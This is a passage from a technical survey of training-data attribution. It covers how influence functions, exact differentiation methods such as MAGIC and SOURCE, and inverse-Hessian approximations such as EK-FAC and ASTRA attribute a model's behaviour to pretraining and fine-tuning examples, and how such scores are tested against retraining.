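Neither method has been tried across both pretraining and fine-tuning. In the tests on language models, both started from a fixed pretrained checkpoint and attributed behavior only to fine-tuning data. In principle, one could treat the two runs as a single long run whose loss changes partway through, and continue the backward pass from fine-tuning into pretraining. This would require pretraining checkpoints and data that outsiders rarely have. Quirke and colleagues (2026), who describe an open-source attribution library in *Bergson*, note that MAGIC and SOURCE are limited to fine-tuning for models such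 as Llama and Qwen, which were released without intermediate checkpoints.

One could combine an exact $J$ with an ordinary influence function for pretraining, as in the design of Raghu and colleagues. The backward pass that scores the fine-tuning examples ends at $u_0=J^\top\nabla m$, which is the input to the pretraining half of a multi-stage score. This hybrid would still require pretraining data and an estimate of $H_{pt}$, but no record of the pretraining run.

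### When training is sensitive to its starting point

A derivative predicts the effect of a small change only while the response stays roughly linear. Suppose each step enlarges a shift by 5%. After 200 steps the derivative is about 17,000, so a shift of $10^{-6}$ grows to 0.017, which may still be small enough for the prediction to hold. For a shift of 0.001, the predicted growth is to 17. Long before that, the original and shifted runs would probably have settled in different minima, and the derivative would not usefully predict the difference between them.

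In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested how sensitive training is to small perturbations. They copied a network, perturbed one copy slightly and trained both with identical batches and random choices. Then they measured the barrier between the two trained networks. The barrier is the largest amount by which the loss, along the straight line between the two sets of weights, exceeds the value interpolated from the losses at the two ends. A large barrier suggests that the networks ended up in separate low-loss regions.

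For a small image network trained from random weights, perturbing a single weight at the start was enough to produce a barrier. The same perturbations had much less effect by 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through, only perturbations of about 10% of the initial weight scale produced a barrier.

Their fine-tuning experiments are directly relevant to $J$ because they perturb the parameters that fine-tuning starts from or soon reaches. Pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialized ones. When ResNet-50, an image network, was transferred between datasets with 10 and 100 classes, a fully pretrained starting point was more stable than one taken 0.24% of the way through pretraining. Transfer from 100 classes to 10 was also more stable than the reverse.

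Language models didn't follow the same pattern. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints of MultiBERT, a text model, after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps. On two of the five tasks, question-answer matching and textual entailment, the most heavily pretrained checkpoint had the largest barriers. Fine-tuning OLMo, a larger language model, on math problems could also become less stable with more pretraining. So we can't assume that a well-trained base model makes $J$ reliable.

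These experiments don't compare any actual change with the one $J$ predicts. Two runs can end in the same region and still respond nonlinearly to a perturbation, and the perturbations tested were probably much larger than the shift from removing one sentence among millions. In the image tests, the distance between the runs did not grow exponentially, so simple chaos doesn't describe them well.

*MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence, using exact derivatives. It applied MAGIC to an 86-million-parameter language model trained from scratch on web text and arithmetic. The derivative grew by 0.4 to 0.5% with each step backward through training, or by a factor of at least $10^{52}$ over 30,518 steps. As a result, 44.7% of the scores were not finite numbers. Capping the derivative's size removed the overflow, but the linear datamodeling score was only 0.22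 and 0.17 in two runs, close to chance.

Short windows worked far better. For a 152-million-parameter model, four 100-step windows had median scores of at least 0.86, and three of them reached 0.99. A 400-step window in the smaller model scored $-0.08$, but its batch size also differed, so length alone may not explain the low score.

Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues also trained models in two phases, first without arithmetic and then with it. Windows inside the second phase scored above 0.99, but the scores covered only data from that phase. Their results suggest that exact differentiation back through pretraining would often fail even with every checkpoint available, but are more encouraging for an exact $J$ over a short fine-tuning run.

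Ilyas and Engstrom answer the objection partly by requiring smooth training, meaning that a small change in the example weights changes the derivative only slightly. Doubling the extra weight on an example should then roughly double its effect. They concede that many standard training routines are not smooth, but say that one can often modify a routine to make it so. The scores then describe the modified routine, so they are little help with a model that someone has already trained.

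Another reply is to average over runs. If we want the expected effect over different initial weights and batch orders, averaging should partly cancel out the random variation between runs. Wang and colleagues found that averaging scores over independently trained models often raised their correlation with retraining results from about 0.5 to 0.6.

For two-stage models, repeating only fine-tuning is feasible and would average out noise in $J$, but the noise in pretraining would remain unless one also pretrained several models. Averaging also works poorly when a few runs have enormous derivatives that dominate the mean. An average doesn't explain why this particular model made an error, which was our original question. This distinction matters in practice. When Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues scored the same blocks of text in runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimizers, the rankings correlated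 at only $-0.01$ to 0.09.

### Three or more stages

Many models go through more than one round of fine-tuning. If $J_s$ is the initialization Jacobian of stage $s$, the influence of a pretraining example after $S$ stages is

$$I(z,x_t)=-\nabla m^\top J_S\,J_{S-1}\cdots J_2\,H_{pt}^{-1}\nabla\ell_{pt}(z,\theta_{pt}).$$

For an example from a later stage, the chain starts with that stage's response and includes only the Jacobians after it. SOURCE has the same form, with one exponential per segment. If a stage replaces the head, only the shift in the shared layers carries forward.

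When all stages have the same curvature axes, the surviving fractions multiply. If a shift along one axis keeps 37% of its size through one stage and 90% through the next, it keeps 33% overall. In general the axes differ, and then the order of the stages matters. Suppose one stage erases everything along the second of two axes, and another keeps only what lies along the diagonal between them. A shift along the second axis disappears if the erasing stage comes first, but if that stage comes second, half of the shift's size survives, now along the first axis. Errors multiply as well, so if each of three Jacobians is 20% too large, the final score is 73% too large.

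The chain also omits any direct link between stages that aren't adjacent. For example, a later loss may penalize the model's outputs for moving away from those of an earlier checkpoint. That checkpoint's parameters, $\theta_{ref}$, then affect every update, so the recursion for the Jacobian gains the term $-\eta_t\,\partial^2L_t/\partial\theta\,\partial\theta_{ref}$ at each step. This penalty resembles the proximity penalty, except that it is part of the training.

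#### When the model generates its own training data

Reinforcement learning violates an assumption behind all of these products. The model writes its own answers, receives rewards for them and updates its parameters to make rewarded answers more likely, so a change in pretraining changes both the later training data and how the model responds to them. MAGIC assumes a fixed pool of examples and fixed batches, and SOURCE assumes stable average gradients within a segment.

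If we hold the sampled answers fixed when we differentiate the update, the derivative can have the wrong sign. Suppose a model with one parameter $\theta$ gives the correct answer with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and receives a reward of 1 when it does. The expected update is proportional to $p(1-p)$, and its derivative with respect to $\theta$ is $p(1-p)(1-2p)$. At $p=0.2$ this is 0.096, so if two models start with slightly different $\theta$, the gap between them grows, because the one with the higher $\theta$ produces more correct answers to learn from. With the answers held fixed, the derivative is $-p^2(1-p)=-0.032$, which implies that the gap shrinks.

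For this expected update, the missing term is easy to add. It is the average of the reward times the squared derivative of the answer's log-probability. In a real run, however, the model samples a limited number of long answers, so estimates of this term would probably be noisy. Fixing the random numbers doesn't help much either, because a tiny shift in the parameters leaves an answer unchanged until one token flips, after which the rest of the answer may be different.

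### Attributing behavior to whole stages

Sometimes the goal is to attribute a behavior to a whole training stage rather than to individual examples. Zhang and colleagues define a stage's effect as the difference between the final model and the model that would have resulted without that stage's updates. To estimate it, they take the change that each update made to the parameters and velocity, carry it forward through the matrices for momentum and weight decay, and add up the results. The stage's score is the product of this sum and the query's gradient. Because they measure log-likelihood, their score is positive when the stage helped.

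Ordinary influence scores could not be summed to answer this question, because the gradients of all the examples add up to zero at a pretraining minimum. The scores then add up to zero too, so the formula would predict that deleting the whole pretraining set has no effect.

To check their estimates, Zhang and colleagues skipped each of three training stages in turn and ran the other two. The table shows the correlation, across test examples, between the estimated and actual effects.

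| Data | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits at three rotation angles | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Celebrity photographs | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Online comments | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Chest X-rays from three countries | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

The model for the online comments was a pretrained Gemma-3. Its three stages were all fine-tuning and did not include the original pretraining.

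They also divided training on the photographs into ten stages and looked for the ones in which the model learned to associate blond hair with gender. Skipping the two stages with the highest scores lowered the log-likelihood of the gender label by 0.113, and skipping the one with the lowest score raised it by 0.086. The scores can therefore help identify stages worth inspecting.

Their error bound grows with the square of the size of the stage's updates and exponentially with the number of steps from the stage's start to the end of training, so it is largest for pretraining. Even without chaos, estimating a stage's effect by adding up the effects of skipping each step can be wrong. For example, on a quadratic loss where each step removes 10% of the remaining distance to the minimum, skipping any single step early in a long run hardly matters, because the later steps make up for it. These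 small effects add up to almost nothing, even though skipping the whole stage would leave the model where it started. After 10 steps, the estimate is 0.39 of the initial distance and the true effect is 0.65. After 100 steps, the estimate is 0.0003 and the true effect is nearly 1.

If this error shrank all the estimates for a stage by the same factor, a correlation across test examples would not reveal it. Comparisons between stages are more vulnerable to it, because a stage that ran almost to convergence could score near zero while a short stage after it got most of the credit or blame.

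## Computing the scores for large models

Both implicit methods, the one for frozen parameters and the one with a proximity penalty, require the inverses of two curvature matrices, which no one can compute explicitly for a large network. For ELMo's 93.6 million parameters, the Hessian would have almost 9 quadrillion entries, or about 35 petabytes at four bytes each, and the number of operations needed to invert it grows with the cube of the number of parameters. Practical methods therefore compute inverse-Hessian-vector products, the results of applying $H^{-1}$ to given vectors, without ever forming $H^{-1}$ itself.

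### The order of the calculation

With a proximity penalty, the calculation for one query goes through these steps:

$$v_0=\nabla m(x_t,\theta_{ft}),\qquad v_1=\alpha(H_{ft}+\alpha I)^{-1}v_0,\qquad v_2=H_{pt}^{-1}v_1,$$

$$I(z,x_t)=-v_2^\top\,\nabla\ell_{pt}(z,\theta_{pt}).$$

We multiply the query gradient by the inverse of the fine-tuning curvature matrix, then by the inverse of the pretraining curvature matrix. We then take the dot product of the result with the gradient of each candidate (a pretraining example we want to score). Both matrices are symmetric, so we can apply their inverses to the query gradient instead of to each candidate's gradient. The order of the inverses still matters, because the product of two symmetric matrices is generally not symmetric.

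When the features are frozen, $v_1$ is instead the query's combined gradient along the direct and indirect paths, and computing it takes one inverse product for the new head. Chen and colleagues set the entries of $v_1$ for the discarded pretraining head to zero. The pretraining inverse product and the dot products are the same as before.

Only the dot product involves $z$, so scoring 10,000 candidates takes two inverse products and 10,000 gradients. Starting from the candidates instead would take 10,000 pretraining inverse products. The calculation is also linear in the query gradient, so to find which pretraining examples affect the total loss on a test set, we can sum the test gradients first and still compute only two inverse products.

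Bao and colleagues instead apply the fine-tuning inverse to the query gradient and the pretraining inverse to each candidate's gradient, then take the dot product of the two results. The scores are the same, but each candidate can take much more computation. With their approximation, applying the inverse to a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs takes about 10,000 multiplications per weight, while computing the gradient for a text of 512 tokens takes about 1,500. This arrangement saves work only if someone stores the candidates' results and reuses them for many queries, and each stored result is as large as the part of the model being analyzed.

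### Why two inverses amplify errors

If the curvature is 1 along one axis and 0.001 along another, applying one inverse gives the flatter axis 1,000 times as much weight as the steeper one. If both stages have the same axes and curvatures, applying both inverses gives the flatter axis a million times as much.

Errors in the curvature grow in the same way. Suppose the estimate is 0.0005 too low on both axes. Along the steep axis, this changes the result by about 0.1% after two inverses. Along the flat axis, the estimated curvature is half the true value, so one inverse doubles the result and two quadruple it. Damping of $10^{-4}$ in each stage reduces this error only from a factor of 4 to a factor of 3.4. More damping would reduce it further, but would also change the score we are trying to compute.

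In practice the two stages have different axes, so an error from the fine-tuning inverse spreads over several pretraining axes. The pretraining inverse then magnifies the part of the error along the flattest of these axes.

The flat directions contain much of the signal, although dropping them would be convenient. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues computed single-stage scores for two small image classifiers using only directions with curvature above a threshold, and varied the threshold from $10^{-1}$ to $10^{-5}$. The scores predicted the results of retraining better as they lowered the threshold and included flatter directions. A two-stage method therefore probably needs the flat directions, even though its errors are largest there.

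### Conjugate gradients

Chen and colleagues compute both inverse products with conjugate gradients, an iterative solver. To find $H^{-1}b$, it minimizes the quadratic

$$\tfrac12x^\top Hx-b^\top x.$$

The gradient of this expression is $Hx-b$, which is zero at $x=H^{-1}b$. Each iteration multiplies $H$ by the current search direction using two backward passes through the network, without forming $H$. The solver then moves along that direction and computes a new one that does not undo its earlier progress.

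This requires $H$ to have only positive eigenvalues. With a negative eigenvalue, the quadratic has no minimum, because it keeps falling in that direction. Because the Hessian of a trained network can have such eigenvalues, Chen and colleagues minimize

$$\tfrac12x^\top H^2x-b^\top Hx$$

instead. Its gradient is $H(Hx-b)$, so the solution is again $H^{-1}b$. Squaring makes every eigenvalue positive as long as none is zero.

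The price is slower convergence. The speed of conjugate gradients depends on the condition number $\kappa$, the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue. The usual bound on the error shrinks by a factor of

$$\frac{\sqrt\kappa-1}{\sqrt\kappa+1}$$

per iteration, and squaring the matrix squares $\kappa$. If $\kappa$ is 10,000 for a positive definite $H$, cutting the bound by a factor of 100 takes about 230 iterations. With $H^2$ it takes about 23,000, each with two Hessian products instead of one. This is a worst case, and the solver is faster when the eigenvalues form a few clusters.

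Squaring also leaves the solution hard to interpret where the curvature is negative. Along a direction with curvature $-0.01$, the solution multiplies the vector by $-100$. For the pretraining Hessian, this implies that extra weight on $z$ moves the parameters in the direction that *raises* the loss on $z$. A saddle point would move this way, but a training run would move away from the saddle point. The Gauss-Newton matrix has no directions of negative curvature.

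When $H^2$ is badly conditioned, Chen and colleagues add damping to it and solve $(H^2+\lambda I)x=Hb$. Along a direction with curvature $h$, the inverse then becomes

$$\frac{h}{h^2+\lambda}.$$

Ordinary damping gives $1/(h+\lambda)$, which is largest in the flattest directions. The factor above peaks at $h=\sqrt\lambda$ and falls to zero as the curvature does. In the paper's test on handwritten digits, the damping for the pretraining Hessian is 0.01. If this was added to the squared matrix, a direction with curvature 0.001 gets a factor of about 0.1, compared with about 91 under ordinary damping with the same $\lambda$, and contributes almost nothing to the score. In the other image test, the pretraining damping is $10^{-8}$, a million times smaller, so the two tests compute the pretraining half of the score quite differently.

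#### Time

Chen and colleagues give the cost of a score as $O((mp_1+np_2)r)$, which in the notation used here is

$$O\big((Np_1+Mp_2)\,r\big).$$

$N$ and $M$ are the numbers of pretraining and fine-tuning examples, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the numbers of parameters in the pretrained and fine-tuned models, and $r$ is the number of solver iterations. The amount of computation grows linearly with the size of the model and the data, but each solver iteration requires at least one full pass over both datasets. With 200 iterations, the solver alone would take at least 200 passes over the pretraining data.

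The paper's image tests estimate the pretraining Hessian from 1,000 sampled examples. Scoring all the CIFAR-10 pretraining images (10,000 birds and frogs) with 200 iterations per inverse took 230 seconds on one V100 GPU. The small sample saves a lot of time but makes the flat directions harder to estimate, and the two inverses magnify errors most in those directions.

The ELMo experiment scored 1,000 sentences for each query, averaging 0.94 seconds per sentence. At that rate, scoring all 30 million sentences for a single query would take about 326 days on one machine. This may be an overestimate, because the average may include time spent computing the two inverse products, which would not grow with the number of sentences. The work is also easy to divide between machines. Even so, scoring an entire corpus with this method is practical only for someone with many machines or very few queries.

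### EK-FAC

Conjugate gradients must repeat its whole computation for every new query. EK-FAC does most of its computation once, by building an approximation of the Gauss-Newton matrix whose inverse is easy to apply to any vector.

It first ignores all interactions between different weight matrices, so each has its own block of curvature. Consider one layer with inputs $a$ and outputs $s=Wa$. Let $g$ be the gradient of the model's log-probability with respect to $s$, for a label drawn from the model's own predictions. The gradient for the weight from input $i$ to output $j$ is $a_ig_j$, and the layer's block of the Gauss-Newton matrix contains the averages of all products of two such gradients. If $a$ and $g$ are independent, these averages factor, and the block becomes a Kronecker product of two small matrices:

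$$G_{\text{layer}}\approx A\otimes S,\qquad A=\mathbb E[aa^\top],\quad S=\mathbb E[gg^\top].$$

Each axis of $A$ pairs with each axis of $S$, and the curvature along the pair is the product of their eigenvalues. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, the full block would have 16 trillion entries, while $A$ and $S$ together have 17 million.

The independence assumption can be badly wrong. Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and there are two equally common cases. In one case, the input is $(2,0)$ and the output gradient is $(\pm1,0)$. In the other, the input is $(0,1)$ and the output gradient is $(0,\pm3)$. Then $A$ has eigenvalues 2 and 0.5, $S$ has eigenvalues 0.5 and 4.5, and the axes are the four weights.

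| Weight | True curvature | Product of eigenvalues | EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 to output 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Input 1 to output 2 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Input 2 to output 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Input 2 to output 2 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 4.5 |

The plain product assigns the highest curvature to a weight that has none, because it assumes that large values of input 1 occur together with large gradients at output 2. EK-FAC keeps the axes but replaces the products with the average squared gradient along each axis, which it measures in another pass over the data. In this example, that gives the exact answer. In a real layer, the true axes may not be pairs of an input axis and an output axis, so the result is still approximate.

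To apply the inverse to a vector, EK-FAC reshapes the vector into a matrix $V$ like $W$ and rotates it into the axes. It then divides each entry by the measured curvature plus damping and rotates the result back:

$$(G_{\text{layer}}+\lambda I)^{-1}V\approx Q_S\left[\frac{Q_S^\top VQ_A}{\Lambda+\lambda}\right]Q_A^\top.$$

$Q_A$ and $Q_S$ contain the axes of $A$ and $S$, $\Lambda$ contains the measured curvatures, and the division is entry by entry.

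Ignoring the interactions between layers can change a score's sign as well as its size. When layers can compensate for each other, treating each one separately has the same effect as holding the old head fixed in the frozen-feature calculation, which reversed the direction of a shift in the two-parameter example. A two-stage score ignores these interactions in both stages.

### EK-FAC for both stages

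Bao and colleagues fit one set of EK-FAC factors to the pretrained model on pretraining data and another to the fine-tuned model on fine-tuning data. Each fit requires two passes over a sample of the data and a separate computation to find the axes. Someone who analyzes several fine-tuned versions of one base model could reuse the pretraining factors for all of them.

For a weight matrix with $d$ inputs and $p$ outputs, the two sets of axes and the curvatures take up

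$$d^2+p^2+dp$$

numbers. The attention matrices in their models are square, so this is three times the size of the weights themselves. In the feed-forward (MLP) layers, one side is four times as long as the other, and the ratio is $21/4=5.25$. These figures are per model, so a two-stage score needs both twice. With a billion weights, a third of them in attention and the rest in MLP layers, the factors for both stages come to about 9 billion numbers, or 36 gigabytes at four bytes each.

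The sample used to fit the pretraining factors can distort the scores. For BLOOM-560m, a multilingual model, Bao and colleagues use only the English Wikipedia part of its pretraining data. For one of their analyses of dolly-v2-3b, they use about 0.33% of the pretraining corpus. Suppose the curvature in some parameter direction is zero on Wikipedia but 0.1 on code, and code makes up a tenth of the data, so the true average is 0.01. With damping of $10^{-4}$, the score calculation should multiply a gradient in that direction by about 99, but the Wikipedia estimate multiplies it by 10,000. A Wikipedia sentence with a gradient in that direction would then seem far more influential than it was, because the sample contains no code.

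Bao and colleagues also leave out the embedding, output and normalization layers. They expect this to make little difference because these layers have few parameters and probably store little knowledge. The claim about size doesn't hold for BLOOM-560m, where the embeddings for about 250,000 tokens make up roughly 257 million of the model's 559 million parameters. If a pretraining sentence mattered mainly because it changed how the model represents a rare name, the score would not include that effect.

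Because $\alpha$ is merged into the damping of the fine-tuning curvature, a single constant both stabilizes the inverse and sets how much of a pretraining shift survives fine-tuning. Raising it to stabilize the inverse also strengthens the assumed link between the stages. If the ranking then improves, we can't tell whether the cause was a more stable inverse or a better model of fine-tuning.

#### Choosing which texts to score

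Even when the inverses are quick to compute, ranking a whole corpus requires the gradient of every text in it, which Bao and colleagues say takes as much computation as one epoch of training. They avoid this by scoring only a small set of candidates. A separate model converts the query and the pretraining documents into embeddings (vectors that represent their meaning), and a nearest-neighbor search selects the documents closest to the query. Grosse and colleagues had earlier selected candidates by word overlap. Embeddings can also find paraphrases that share few words with the query.

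Because the filter selects texts that resemble the query, it can miss influential texts that don't, such as a document in another language, a piece of code or a text from which the model learned a style of answering. Bao and colleagues want to find a few texts with positive influence (in their sign convention, texts that support the model's answer). Similarity is a reasonable guide for that purpose, but a poor guide to the source of a strange behavior, when we may not know what the responsible texts are about.

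Filtering also makes the results look better than they are. If every candidate is about the same topic as the query, the top-ranked one will be too, even if the influence scores are random. So the top result is evidence for the scores only if it is more relevant than the average candidate.

One partial check is to score a random sample of the corpus as well. If none of 10,000 randomly chosen texts scores as high as the top candidates, we can be about 95% confident that at most 0.03% of the corpus does. In a corpus of 30 million texts, the filter could still have missed up to 9,000 such texts.

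### How accurate is EK-FAC?

Bao and colleagues compared EK-FAC with other methods on a small language model with about 1.6 million analyzed parameters, trained on the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text. They used 10 test texts as queries, scored 500 training texts for each, and measured the rank correlation between these scores and those from conjugate gradients. The model had only one training stage.

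LiSSA, the iterative solver that Koh and Liang used, sums a truncated Neumann series using small batches of data. Arnoldi iteration keeps only the directions with the largest curvature. TRAK compresses gradients by random projection and averages over several models trained on random subsets of the data.

| Method | Rank correlation | One-time cost | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.612 | 1.17 hours | 3.6 s |
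| EK-FAC, MLP weights only | 0.523 | 1.14 hours | 2.6 s |
| LiSSA | 0.518 | none | 1.25 hours |
| Gradient dot product | 0.219 | none | 5.8 s |
| Arnoldi iteration | 0.071 | 3.35 hours | 235 s |
| TRAK | 0.013 | 18.6 hours | 0.05 s |
| Conjugate gradients (reference) | – | none | 914 s |

Including its one-time setup, EK-FAC takes less total time than LiSSA from the first query and less than conjugate gradients from the fifth. The plain dot product took longer per query than EK-FAC even though it skips the inverse, so the times per query depend partly on the code.

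The correlations are harder to interpret because the reference is itself an estimate. To save computation, Bao and colleagues compared the methods with conjugate gradients instead of retraining. They ran the solver on small batches, so the matrix changed slightly between iterations, although the theory of conjugate gradients assumes a fixed matrix. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues note that conjugate gradients tends to perform poorly under these conditions. Some of the disagreement with EK-FAC may therefore come from errors in the reference.

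TRAK's correlation of 0.013 is also weak evidence against it because TRAK measures the model's output differently and averages over models trained on half of the data. It could disagree with an influence function for this one model and still predict the results of retraining reasonably well.

Bao and colleagues also conclude that attention weights contribute only 14.5% of the total influence, though they make up 25% of the analyzed parameters. The 14.5% appears to be the relative fall in correlation when attention is left out, since $1-0.523/0.612\approx0.145$. A fall in rank correlation doesn't measure a share of influence. The EK-FAC score is a sum of contributions from each weight matrix, so one could measure the share directly by adding up the attention terms. Judging by their correlations with the reference, analyzing only the MLP weights gives a similar ranking to the full EK-FAC analysis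 in this model. It saves about a quarter of the time per query and almost none of the setup time.

### More accurate inverse products

EK-FAC has no setting that makes it more accurate if one is willing to spend more computation. A Neumann series does, but it converges very slowly in flat directions. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues combine the two in a method called ASTRA. To solve $(G+\lambda I)x=v$, it repeats the update

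$$x_{k+1}=x_k-a\,(P+\tilde\lambda I)^{-1}\big[(G+\lambda I)x_k-v\big],$$

where $P$ is the EK-FAC approximation with its own damping $\tilde\lambda$, and $a$ is a step size. The bracket is the amount by which the current answer fails to solve the equation. It uses the Gauss-Newton matrix itself, estimated from small batches, so errors in EK-FAC affect how fast the method converges but not the answer it approaches.

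If a direction has curvature 0.001, including damping, and EK-FAC estimates it at 0.0015, the EK-FAC answer is a third too small. Starting from that answer, ASTRA reduces the error to about 9% in 200 steps of size 0.01. A plain Neumann series that starts from zero still has an error of 82% after 200 steps, even with a step size of 1.

In the experiments of Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 steps and improved predictions of retraining results in almost all settings. The gain was largest for an image classifier with convolutional layers, for which EK-FAC makes extra assumptions. With averaging over several trained models, the linear datamodeling score was 0.25 for EK-FAC and 0.6 for ASTRA. This suggests that some of the poor results of influence functions come from inaccurate inverses, in addition to the assumptions behind the formula.

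Each of these experiments attributes behavior to the data of a single training run. One uses GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, but it scores only the fine-tuning data. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues also apply ASTRA to SOURCE, which allows for several stages. They use ASTRA to improve the inverse within each segment, but still use EK-FAC for the exponentials that carry a shift through later segments. In a two-stage score, those exponentials are the initialization Jacobian $J$, so ASTRA would improve the pretraining half of the score but not $J$.

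With a proximity penalty, one could run ASTRA once for each inverse. This would take several hundred extra steps per stage for each query and require samples from both datasets, whereas EK-FAC needs only its stored factors. Because the errors of the two inverses compound, the gain in accuracy could be larger than in the single-stage case.

### Choosing the damping without retraining

Damping can matter as much as the choice of solver. In *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested how the settings of common attribution methods affect their linear datamodeling scores. In one test, raising the damping from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-2}$ tripled the score for influence functions computed with conjugate gradients. The best settings differed between models and datasets. The obvious way to find them is to compare predictions with dozens or hundreds of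 retrained models, but influence functions are supposed to avoid that retraining.

They propose a rule that needs only the trained model. Let $g$ be the gradient of the query's measurement and $F$ the average of $\nabla\ell\,\nabla\ell^\top$ over the training examples, which serves as an approximate curvature matrix. For $k=1,2,3$, define

$$t_k=g^\top(F+\lambda I)^{-k}Fg,\qquad \xi=\frac{t_2}{\sqrt{t_1t_3}}.$$

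The quantity $\xi$ lies between 0 and 1. It approaches 1 when damping is so strong that all directions receive nearly the same factor, and it is small when the query gradient spreads over directions with very different factors. The rule is to choose the damping that brings the average $\xi$ over a set of queries closest to 0.5.

For example, suppose two directions have curvatures 1 and $10^{-4}$, and the query gradient is $(1,0.1)$. Then $\xi$ is about 0.07 at $\lambda=0.001$ and above 0.99 at $\lambda=0.1$, and it passes 0.5 at about $\lambda=0.007$. At that damping, the flat direction gets a factor of about 146 instead of 10,000, so it still counts for much more than the steep one but doesn't completely dominate the score.

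Wang, Deng and colleagues prove that more damping helps as long as $\xi$ is below a certain quantity. Computing that quantity would require retraining, so they replace it with a constant, 0.5, chosen from experience. Thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6 worked about as well. In six settings, including image classifiers and a model that generates music, the rule usually gave a damping value that scored much better than no damping and was often close to the best. Setting the damping to a fixed quantile of the eigenvalues worked less consistently.

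Like the main tests of ASTRA, this work covers only one training stage. The rule may extend to the pretraining inverse if we replace $g$ with $v_1$, the vector produced by the fine-tuning step, since $v_1$ serves as the query gradient there. This needs testing, because the theory behind the rule assumes that the query resembles the training data, and a fine-tuning query may be nothing like pretraining text.

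The rule is harder to justify for the fine-tuning inverse, where the constant includes $\alpha$. A value of $\alpha$ that gives $\xi=0.5$ may not match how much of a pretraining shift the fine-tuning run preserved. The length of the run, which SOURCE links to damping, is a better guide. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues already use SOURCE's damping value in their single-stage influence functions. If a two-stage method set both $\lambda_{pt}$ and $\alpha$ this way, any further damping in the fine-tuning inverse could stay small and separate.

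## Tests against retraining

A multi-stage influence score predicts how a query's loss would change if pretraining and fine-tuning were repeated without a given pretraining example. The direct test is to retrain the model this way and compare the actual change in loss with the prediction. But there are several ways to retrain, and a score may accurately predict the result of one but not another.

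In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) separate three choices that define such a comparison: which behavior to measure, what to do to the training example, and what training follows. They vary one choice at a time on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. Their model is a regularized linear classifier whose loss has a single minimum, so they can compute the outcomes almost exactly. They measure agreement between two rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and near 0 for unrelated ones.

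Ranking examples by the effect of removing them gave nearly the same order as ranking them by the effect of giving each an extra weight of $10^{-5}$ ($\tau=0.980$). With an extra weight of 0.1, agreement fell to 0.771. Measuring the raw output for the query's class instead of the loss changed the ranking much more ($\tau=0.408$). Changing the training process made the largest difference, as the ranking after one gradient step was almost uncorrelated with the ranking from the inverse Hessian, which describes training to a new minimum ($\tau=0.043$). Two tests can therefore disagree even if neither contains any approximation error.

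Removing a training example and giving it extra weight should change the query's loss in opposite directions. With a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, this happened for only about 5% of examples, and the two methods gave unrelated rankings ($\tau=-0.052$ at a weight of $10^{-3}$). One possible explanation is that the network had not converged. Li and colleagues measured both effects by training further from the trained weights. That further training could itself move the loss in the same direction in both cases, which could give the two effects the same sign.

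### What to fix and what to vary

A two-stage test has to settle these questions for both the pretraining and fine-tuning runs. If both restart with the original random seeds and batch order, the test measures how this particular model would have changed. Deleting a record normally shifts every later record in the sequence, so it is safer to keep the record in place and set its weight to zero. In their tests of exact differentiation, Lee and colleagues resume training from a stored optimizer state with the data in the same order, so that retraining measures the quantity their scores predict.

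When retraining uses new random seeds, the test measures an average over possible models, and one retraining gives a noisy estimate of that average. Suppose the true effects of different examples have a standard deviation of 1 and retraining adds noise with a standard deviation of 2. Even perfect scores would then have a correlation of only $1/\sqrt{1+4}\approx0.45$ with the results. Averaging 20 retrainings per example raises this maximum correlation to 0.91.

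The two stages contribute separately to the noise. If pretraining adds variance $p$ and fine-tuning adds $f$, then $P$ pretraining runs with $F$ fine-tuning runs each leave a variance of

$$\frac{p}{P}+\frac{f}{PF}.$$

With $p=f=1$, one pretraining run followed by 20 fine-tuning runs leaves a variance of 1.05, while four pretraining runs with five fine-tuning runs each leave 0.30. Repeating only fine-tuning, which takes less compute, is therefore a poor way to reduce the noise.

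Continuing training from the existing weights without the example avoids most of this computation. However, Bae and colleagues warn, citing their 2022 study, that the result may reflect the extra training steps instead of the missing example, especially if the network had not converged. One control is to train a baseline model from the same weights for the same number of steps with nothing removed.

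### One example or a random half of the data

Removing a single example from a large dataset usually changes the model so little that training noise hides the effect. Bae and colleagues found that every attribution method they tested was much less accurate when retraining left out only one example.

Removing many examples at once helps because effects differ much more between random subsets than between single examples. If effects add up, the combined effects of random halves of $N$ examples have a spread about $\sqrt N/2$ times that of single effects, or 50 times with 10,000 examples. If the retraining noise is ten times the spread of single effects, perfect scores would correlate with the measured effects at about 0.10 for single removals and 0.98 for random halves.

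The linear datamodeling score (LDS) uses this design. For a query $x_t$ and random subsets $S_1,S_2,\dots$ of the training data, it is

$$\text{LDS}(x_t)=\rho\Big(\big\{\bar m(x_t,S_j)\big\}_j,\ \big\{\textstyle\sum_{z\in S_j}I(z,x_t)\big\}_j\Big),$$

where $\bar m(x_t,S_j)$ is the query's loss after training on $S_j$, averaged over several seeds, and $\rho$ is the Spearman rank correlation. The final figure is an average over many queries.

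Removing a random half of the examples is a much larger change than the tiny change in weight that defines an influence function. For example, if a model fits the mean of $N$ numbers, removing any half of them shifts the mean by exactly twice the amount that the formula predicts. The predicted shifts are still in the right order, so the LDS is 1 for any query whose loss increases with the mean.

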